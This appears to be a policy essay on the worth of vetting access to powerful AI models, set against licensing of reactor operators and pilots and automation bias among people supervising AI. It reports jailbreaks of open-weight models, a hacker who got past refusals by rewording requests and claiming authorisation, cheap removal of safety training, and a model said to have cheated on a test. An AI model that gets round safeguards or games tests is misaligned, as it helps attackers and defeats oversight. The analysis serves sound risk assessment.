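An extortionist who wants a hospital's patient records may give up if a developer denies him access to its model, or he may download another one. The harm that vetting prevents depends on how many such people it keeps from using the restricted model and how much harm they can still do without it.

### A simple model

Let d be the share of malicious users whom vetting stops or deters, and let s be the share of their intended harm that these people still cause by other means. Suppose that malicious users would cause an amount of harm H if the developer vetted nobody. Those who get through vetting cause (1 − d)H, and the others cause dsH with different tools. Subtracting both from H gives the harm prevented:

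H − (1 − d)H − dsH = d(1 − s)H

With d = 0.9 and s = 0.5, vetting prevents 45% of the harm. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative, because nobody knows the true values.

| Harm prevented | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| d = 0.9 | 81% | 45% | 9% |
| d = 0.99 | 89% | 50% | 10% |

Stricter vetting prevents little additional harm when attackers have good alternatives. When s is 0.9, raising d from 0.5 to 0.99 prevents only another 5% of the harm. A mediocre check on a model with no substitute prevents as much harm as a strict check on a model with a fair substitute.

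The formula treats all malicious users as equally harmful, so it overstates how much harm vetting prevents. State-backed hackers can pass by setting up a plausible company, and they can also do more damage than most malicious users. Suppose 10 of 100 malicious users pass, and those 10 would have caused half the total harm. Vetting then stops 90% of the users but only 50% of the harm, so d should be 0.5, not 0.9. With s at 0.5, the reduction is 25% instead of 45%.

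H must also be the harm that would result if everyone had the access that approved users get. Vetting may lead to more harm than refusing everyone would, because some impostors will pass.

### What attackers can use instead

Open-weight models are the most important substitute, since no developer can check who runs them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how far they trail the best closed models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed the earlier leading model's.

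According to Epoch AI, the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests (perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones) and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. This gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven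 months older.

AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber capabilities, so a developer can't use them to decide how long to restrict a biology model. The evidence on biology is more limited. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on biology tasks too, and refused none of the dual-use ones.

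A newer model, GLM-5.3, has since taken the lead among open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scores as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier.

A lag in months doesn't translate directly into a value for s, because an older model may do nearly all of one job and none of another. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found both in July when they tested the open-weight model Kimi K3. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 would have been useless to someone who needed that outcome, so s would be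 near zero.

The same model did much better at attacking the simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in 10 attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. One success in ten may be enough for an extortionist who can try repeatedly against a weakly defended hospital. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

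Another comparison suggests an even closer substitute. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian-language news item, reports that an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two network-attack tests by the company Vals, while OpenAI's best model for vetted partners completed 81%. If harm rose in proportion to tasks completed, which is a strong assumption, s would be about 0.9.

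Safeguards on open-weight models do little to change this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but an independent test also suggests that the safeguards are weak. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of 13 attack scenarios set by the testing company Irregular. It completed only three, though that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

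### What access is worth to a novice

Vetting also prevents little if the restricted model wouldn't have helped the attacker. In biology, people worry that a model could guide an untrained person through work that used to require an expert. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants, published in February 2026. Of the novices who could use AI models, 5.2% achieved the main outcome, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

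The percentages amount to about four successful people in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't establish that vetting novices would prevent no harm. Taken at face value, the result does imply this, because a novice whom vetting turned away would lose nothing and s would be 1. But a rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6, and at the upper end, AI would nearly double the rate. The trial rules out a very large effect on completing the work, but not one that would worry a government.

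The models in the trial also dated from mid-2025. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, released a year later, found that it could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons. Both results can be right, because the models differ and a company's test of a model differs from a trial of beginners in a laboratory. Repeating the trial with current models and several times as many people would reveal more about the value of vetting biologists than another benchmark would.

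### Buying time for repairs

Even a temporary restriction may help if defenders repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent model. AISI calls this interval a "preparation time".

Suppose that s is 0.2 for the first five months after a release and 0.9 once a comparable open-weight model appears, and that vetting stops 90% of malicious users throughout. Vetting then prevents 72% of the harm in the first five months and 9% afterwards, or about 35% over a year if the potential for harm is the same every month. Now suppose that early access also lets defenders repair the flaws behind 30% of the later harm, which they would not otherwise have done. Harm in the last seven months then falls by about 36% instead of 9%, with most of that reduction coming from the repairs, and harm over the year falls by about 51%.

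The counts from Project Glasswing show that defenders used the time to look for flaws, but not how many they repaired. The best evidence of repair comes from individual cases, such as the two Chrome flaws that OpenAI reported and Google fixed. OpenAI's Linux patches are weaker evidence, because a patch can be prepared but never installed.

Besides its credits for open-source projects, Anthropic says it donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations through Glasswing. This funding makes repairs more likely, but we can't tell from it how many flaws people fixed before GLM-5.3 came out, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

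Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Firefox's developers add fixes to the browser's public source code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Lee used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Until users update, anyone with an open-weight model could try the same.

In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A longer head start for security companies won't help a hospital that can't install their fixes in time.

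Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Governments can improve DNA screening and develop vaccines, but that takes much longer than a few months. Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation for a year is still valuable in itself, but a short delay like this is less likely to leave people permanently safer.

### How many attackers vetting stops

OpenAI tells applicants that vetting and its other safeguards together "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm", but it gives no figure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people applied for special access, how many it refused, how many it later removed, or how many approved users it caught misusing a model. Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals combine all its users. Without separate numbers for special access, nobody outside the companies can estimate d, and even the companies can't count the attackers who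 passed vetting unnoticed.

One criminal case suggests how much vetting could add. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cybersecurity writer Uren (2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He gave vague, unskilled instructions and claimed to be doing an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, repeated that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

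The researchers who investigated him learned his name because he had edited his CV on a server he was using for attacks. Someone that careless would probably not have produced a certified colleague, a year-old company and a client reference. For attackers like him, vetting could raise d from nearly zero to a high value.

To estimate d and the cost to honest applicants, outsiders would need at least these figures for each access level:

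- applications, approvals and refusals, with the reasons for refusal
- approved users whom the developer later removed, separating misuse from lapsed paperwork
- confirmed misuse by approved users, compared with misuse by everyone else
- appeals, reversals and waiting times
- the results of test applications by people posing as attackers

If a developer approved 1,000 organisations and found no misuse in a year, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the sample size. That assumes the developer would notice all misuse. If it noticed only half, the upper limit would be about 0.6%.

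Test applications would provide a more direct measure, because the developer's auditor would know which applicants were false. Researchers have already tested company-formation agents and DNA suppliers this way. If an AI developer refused 36 of 40 invented security firms, the estimated catch rate would be 90%, with a margin of error from about 77% to 96%. The test would not count people whom vetting discourages from applying, since hired testers apply whatever the risk, and its results would depend on how realistic the invented firms were. It would still be better evidence than any developer has offered. Companies could give the results to a regulator in confidence if publishing them would help impostors.

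### The cost to defenders

Every week that an honest applicant waits uses up some of the defenders' head start. If open-weight models follow five months behind, that head start is about 22 weeks. A testing firm that waits six weeks for approval loses more than a quarter of it, and a freelancer who can't apply for the upper levels loses all of it. Flaws they would have found stay open longer. Nobody has published an estimate of this loss, which is harder to notice than a break-in because there is no record of the repairs a refused researcher would have made.

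A refused defender can also turn to an open-weight model. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 to run with GLM-5.2, versus $85 for the older Claude models it resembled. Running a model on its own hardware would also let the hospital keep patient data in the building. The same substitutes that raise s for attackers therefore reduce the harm of excluding defenders. If an open-weight model is nearly as good as the restricted one, vetting prevents little harm and withholds little. As the gap widens, vetting prevents more harm, but each wrongful refusal also does more damage.

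Applicants still have to give up some privacy and fill out paperwork. A law-abiding company may also have rules against using a Chinese model, and an extortionist would ignore such rules.

### Futility and delay

Uren argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", because routine hacking no longer requires the best models and anyone can remove the safeguards from open-weight ones. He thinks governments should concentrate on improving security across the public and private sectors.

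He is probably right about routine hacking. The man who broke into 14 companies used models that open-weight ones have since roughly matched, and a hospital that leaves old flaws open gains little from restrictions on the newest model. But the newest models can sometimes break into networks that older ones can't. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from a few months earlier, never did. An attacker targeting such a network would have had a strong reason to seek the restricted model.

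Vetting also preserves options that a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) accept that graded access doesn't eliminate misuse, but argue that it lets a developer keep monitoring users, withdraw access and update safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open model for less than $200. Their proposal is conceptual, and they give no data on how much misuse these options prevent. Monitoring has allowed Anthropic to find and ban attackers, though sometimes only after they had broken into their targets' systems.

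The opposite claim, that even a short delay is worthwhile, depends on how bad things would have been without the delay. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of repair.

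October's events don't settle the matter. A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, which is what early access was for, or that attackers are forcing them to hurry. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal still has to get someone to visit a malicious website. If the delay from April to September let companies fix the worst flaws first, the restriction is part of the reason the month after GLM-5.3's release was quiet, so the quiet can't show that the restriction was unnecessary.

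Using vetting to delay misuse is easiest to justify when the restricted model can do something no open-weight model can, approved defenders get it quickly, and their repairs reach users before a substitute appears. A few months' delay can then prevent harm rather than just postpone it. If the repairs arrive too late, an extortionist who would have used the restricted model to attack a hospital in April can use an open-weight model to attack it in October.

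## Training and licensing reactor operators and pilots

Vetting doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as the hospital engineer pointing her AI agent at the live network. Nuclear plants and airlines guard against such mistakes by making training a condition of doing the job. People can attend a course without learning anything. Training becomes a safety control when trainees must pass a test before working unsupervised and a regulator can later revoke their permission to work.

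### How a reactor operator gets a licence

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987) (10 CFR Part 55) requires reactor operators at US power companies to hold a personal licence from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, before they handle any control that directly affects a reactor's power. Those who direct other operators need a senior operator's licence.

A trainee reactor operator needs her employer to request her licensing exam, certify that she has finished its training, and show that it needs another operator. She must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (the balance that determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away), either at the plant or on a simulator that copies it. During training, she may use the real controls only while a licensed operator is present and directing her. She must also pass the background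 and drug checks required of nuclear staff.

A doctor examines a reactor operator before she gets her licence and every two years afterwards, looking for health problems that could cause errors. If she falls short of the medical standard, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can attach conditions to the licence instead of refusing it.

The written examination samples 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and the version for senior operators adds seven more. The company that runs the plant may write, supervise and grade the examination if the NRC approves the questions first. For the operating test, applicants walk through the plant with an examiner and then work at a simulator, where they have to interpret alarms, handle emergencies and show that they can work as part of a control room team. Applicants who fail can apply again after two months with an account of their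 extra training. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

A reactor operator's licence covers only the plant named on it and expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company. To keep it active, the operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the controls.

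She also has to requalify by taking another operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. Under the standard programme, she practises some emergencies every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and others every two years, such as a fault in an automatic control system. If she does poorly, she may have to take accelerated retraining. The NRC can suspend or revoke her licence for lying on the application, breaking the rules, using illegal drugs, or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation.

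The weak point is that much of the evidence of operators' competence comes from an employer that needs operators. A company short of staff has a reason to write an easy examination. The NRC's approval of the questions and its power to set the examination itself reduce that risk. Companies must also keep operators' requalification papers until the operators' licences are renewed, so inspectors can read their answers.

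### Three Mile Island

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* notes that reactor control room operators already had to pass written and oral examinations in the 1970s. The operators on duty during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had passed these examinations.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the non-nuclear part of Three Mile Island's second unit. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control-room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators judged this by the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system. Because that level was high, they cut back the emergency cooling water to keep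 the tank from filling completely. The core overheated and partly melted. Little radiation escaped, and investigators found no detectable health effects.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), found the operators' training greatly deficient. The training might have been adequate for normal operation, but it gave too little attention to serious accidents. Instructors had taught the operators not to let the pressuriser fill up, which is sensible in normal operation, but following that rule during the accident deprived the core of water. The operators had practised on a simulator owned by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Before the accident, it could not show the pressuriser's water level rising while the pressure fell, the combination that misled them.

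Licence candidates at Three Mile Island scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations. However, candidates at any plant could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on their average mark. Good results showed that candidates had learned the course, which did not cover the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor similar to Three Mile Island's, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at about 9% of full power and they found the open valve after roughly 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions. Those instructions had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of its accident 18 months later.

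### Training after the accident

The NRC first dealt with the examination and the simulators. In 1980 it raised the overall pass mark from 70% to 80% and required at least 70% in every section, so a candidate could no longer offset poor knowledge of emergencies with good marks in physics. NRC records show that the agency published a study of training simulators that June and, in April 1981, set new requirements to correct their weaknesses. Companies gradually replaced shared simulators with copies of their own control rooms. Under today's rules, if trainees perform their required control changes on a simulator, it must model the plant's most recent load of fuel. The company must also keep testing the simulator and correct any differences it finds.

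The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants' training programmes, and a separate board decides whether to accredit them. Accredited programmes follow what the NRC calls a systems approach to training. The company analyses the job, works out what a trained person must be able to do, builds the course around that and tests each trainee against it. It then revises the course based on how trained people perform at work. If the industry had taken that last step after Davis-Besse, the operators at Three Mile Island might have practised with a stuck valve.

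Older emergency procedures were organised by event, so operators had to identify the type of accident before they knew which instructions to follow. At Three Mile Island they identified it wrongly. Newer procedures start from symptoms that operators can measure. For example, if the cooling water is too close to boiling, operators keep the emergency pumps running, whatever the cause. Newer procedures are easier to train for because there are far fewer dangerous symptoms than possible accidents, but they work only if the instruments are accurate.

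The NRC credits these reforms as a whole with making reactors significantly safer. Its list of them includes better valves and instruments, stronger automatic shutdown, emergency drills and at least two resident inspectors for each plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised the industry, also thinks the new training rules improved safety, though they took a long time to arrive. But nobody can say how much any one change helped, because no group of plants got the new equipment and kept the old training.

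GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reviewed eight investigations of the accident and found that most blamed a mixture of equipment failures, inadequate training, poor design and poor procedures. The same crew might have saved the reactor with a gauge showing the water level in the core.

### Pilots and their aircraft

In the United States, the captain of any jet, or of any aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds (about 5,700 kilograms), must also hold a type rating, which is a qualification for that kind of aircraft. Airline co-pilots need one too. Candidates study the aircraft's systems, practise in a simulator that moves and responds like the aircraft, and pass a test with an examiner.

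An airline captain then normally returns to the simulator every six months, and at least one of the two annual visits must include a formal check. Examiners can simulate a fire or an engine failure during take-off, which would be too dangerous to create in a real aircraft. Pilots who fail the check can't fly for the airline until they pass. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, a rule with the same purpose as the minimum number of shifts for reactor operators.

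Repeated tests help only if employers act on the results. In February 2019, a Boeing 767 cargo plane flown by Atlas Air crashed in Texas, killing all three people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, found that the co-pilot had become disoriented and pushed the nose down after accidentally switching on a mode meant for abandoning a landing. He had failed several tests at earlier airlines and had concealed part of that history when Atlas hired him. Each employer had seen only some of the failures, and his licence showed only that he had eventually passed. The board also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration for taking too long to build a shared database of pilots' records.

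### Teaching crews to speak up

In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members mentioned that fuel was running low but did not press the point. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. All three men in the cockpit knew how to fly, and they had fuel gauge readings that could have helped them prevent the crash.

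Airlines responded to this and similar accidents with crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information and challenge one another. Captains learn to ask for other people's views, and junior crew learn to repeat a concern more firmly if nobody acts on it. Crews practise on a full simulated flight, then discuss how they worked together, often using a video of themselves. US airlines have had to provide the training since 1998.

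Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, separate what people thought of crew resource management training from what it changed. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014) pooled 20 studies in acute hospital care, where doctors and nurses have adopted the method.

| Outcome | O'Connor and colleagues | O'Dea and colleagues |
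|---|---|---|
| Reactions to the course | Positive | 4.25 out of 5 on average |
| Attitudes | Large improvement | Small improvement (0.22) |
| Knowledge | Medium improvement | Large improvement (1.05) |
| Behaviour | Large improvement | Large improvement (1.25) |
| Accidents or harm to patients | Too little evidence | Too little evidence |

The numbers in brackets are differences between averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 1.05 in knowledge means the average trained person knew more than about 85% of untrained people.

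The result for behaviour is the most important of those available, because a pilot can enjoy the course and remember its contents but still never contradict a captain. However, researchers usually measured behaviour in simulators or under observation, often soon after the course, when people were likely to be trying hard. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) found that some pilots reject the training and that improvements in attitude fade over time, even with refresher courses.

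Evidence on whether crew resource management (CRM) training prevents accidents is thin, mainly because accidents are rare. If untrained crews had one fatal accident in every 5 million flights and training halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 230 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 10 million flights a year, about the scale of all US airlines together, the two groups would take 46 years to complete. Airline accident rates did fall after CRM spread, but in the same period airlines installed cockpit systems that warn of high ground and nearby aircraft.

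Deaths are common enough in surgery to allow a more useful test of whether training reduces them. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 108 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had trained their operating teams and by 7% in the 34 that had not yet done so. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, and the programme introduced briefings and checklists along with the training. The study still provides a kind of evidence that aviation lacks, although results from surgery may not apply to pilots.

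### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were new Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and if that sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

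Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The FAA had approved Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual. Pilots rated on the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, with no time in a simulator. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required it.

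Boeing assumed pilots would treat an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already knew, and switch off the motor that moves the tail. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, but the NTSB found the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail. A faulty sensor also shook the control column and triggered warnings about speed and altitude, so the real crews had to work out what was happening amid several alarms. Boeing's analysis had found that the result could be catastrophic if pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond.

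Defenders of the aircraft argued, with some evidence, that better pilots would have coped. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that adjusts the tail and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but they had left the engines at take-off power, and at the resulting speed the force of the air probably made the tail too hard to adjust by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew had flown.

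Better training might therefore have saved one or both flights, but it was not an adequate remedy for the design. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix MCAS, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly in time. A course that prepared 99% of people for an emergency would be exceptionally good, but a 1% failure rate is too high when the fault can recur across thousands of aircraft for decades.

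The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they detected a steep angle. The agency also required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator.

### When training works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop trustworthy intuition only where events follow regular patterns and where they get long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Reactors and aircraft behave in regular ways because they obey physical laws, but daily work provides little practice with emergencies. A pilot can retire without ever losing an engine on take-off. In a simulator, she can go through ten engine failures in a morning, immediately see the effect of each response, and repeat the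 ones she handled badly.

Instructors can only build exercises around failures they know about. Before both Three Mile Island and the Lion Air crash, the manufacturer knew more than the people at the controls. To spread knowledge of failures, NASA has run a confidential program since 1976 in which pilots report mistakes and near misses, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. Instructors can learn about a confusing display from these reports before it causes a fatal accident, but only if people trust the program enough to admit their errors.

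Practice must also include unexpected emergencies. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) put 18 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them stalls, sudden wind changes and engine failures. The pilots dealt well with emergencies presented in the form familiar from training, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and much more varied, and some were wrong. A pilot can therefore get a perfect score on a predictable test by memorising it. The experiment was small, but it suggests that examiners should vary when and how things go wrong.

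Skills also go out of date when the equipment changes. A reactor changes slowly, and its operators must keep up with every modification to the design and procedures, but an automated car may behave differently for the driver supervising it after an overnight software update. The 737 MAX kept the type rating of older models, so pilots were qualified to fly it without knowing about a system that could move the tail.

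Finally, people need the authority to act on what they have learned. A US captain may break any flight rule to the extent an emergency requires, and the NRC lets plants depart from their licence conditions in an emergency if a senior operator approves. People don't always use this authority. Airlines tell crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable, but the Flight Safety Foundation, a research and advocacy group, found that crews did so in only about 3% of such cases. Most of the landings they continued ended safely, which taught those crews that they could ignore the rule. Many airlines now let either pilot call off a landing and promise not to punish anyone for it, because a co-pilot who expects trouble over the delay and extra fuel is likely to keep quiet.

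## Training the people who operate and supervise AI systems

People who supervise AI systems spend most of their time watching the systems work correctly. A safety driver in an automated test car may go for hours without touching the brake, and a doctor who consults a language model usually gets a sensible answer. Both still have to notice when the system is wrong and act in time. Pilots and reactor operators, who have a similar job, rehearse failures in simulators and must pass tests to keep working. Few people who supervise AI have to pass comparable tests.

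### How automation bias arises

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. Suppose the hospital's security engineer uses an AI agent to sort alerts. If the agent misses a break-in and she doesn't check for herself, she makes an omission error. If it recommends shutting down a healthy server and she does so even though the logs look normal, she makes a commission error.

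The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier measured both errors in flight simulators in the 1990s. In an experiment reported in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they and Mark Burdick of NASA gave 80 student volunteers flight instruments that were always right, and gave half of them a computer aid as well. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one.

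Professionals made the same mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) showed 25 airline pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. The pilots shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

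When a system has been reliable for a long time, checking it feels pointless. If the engineer's agent is right on 199 of every 200 alerts and she reviews 20 a day, she meets one mistake every ten working days on average, and all her other checks confirm what the agent told her. People also get worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

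*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that people check automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Time pressure may also make each mistake worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using AI, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase. It did lead the pathologists to move further towards the AI's wrong answers.

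Some output is also hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Language models make checking harder still because they can write a convincing justification for a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a model's help. A citation that seemed to support the model's answer made physicians more willing to change their minds, whether the answer was right or wrong. With the citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, while those who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

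A chatbot may also repeat its user's mistake, making the mistake look like a second opinion. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario and then consulted an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, and the more of their errors the assistant repeated, the worse they did in the end. If an engineer tells an AI agent which server she suspects, its answer may be a weaker check on her judgment.

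### What training has changed in experiments

Experience helps people catch wrong suggestions from an AI system, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

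| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group's accuracy still fell by almost half. A clinic would probably soon stop using an aid that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

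Warnings have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that explicit training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing events the system didn't flag). This is plausible because a trained person can question wrong advice but gets no prompt when the system misses an event. Pairs did no better than people working alone, which suggests that just adding a second reviewer who sees the same screen may not help.

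Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and exposed some of them to the aid's rare failures during training. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant information each participant looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more, though the training reduced complacency without eliminating it. The participants who checked least were the most likely to follow a false diagnosis.

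Trainees seem to learn to guard only against the kind of failure they experience in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report a companion experiment, also with 24 people, in which the aid's alarm sometimes stayed silent during training. Those trainees later monitored the plant more closely and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they made as many commission errors as people who had only heard that the aid might fail. With groups this small, the experiment may have missed a modest benefit. Still, an instructor who wants people to catch both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses should probably have them practise with both.

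A single failure by an automated aid can make a strong impression on the people using it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected their behaviour particularly strongly. Airports already do something similar at work, using software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than passengers carry them, and supervisors learn which screeners miss them. A hospital could similarly insert known mistakes into its AI agent's reports, provided someone removed the mistakes before anybody acted on them.

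### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a recent trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each physician worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

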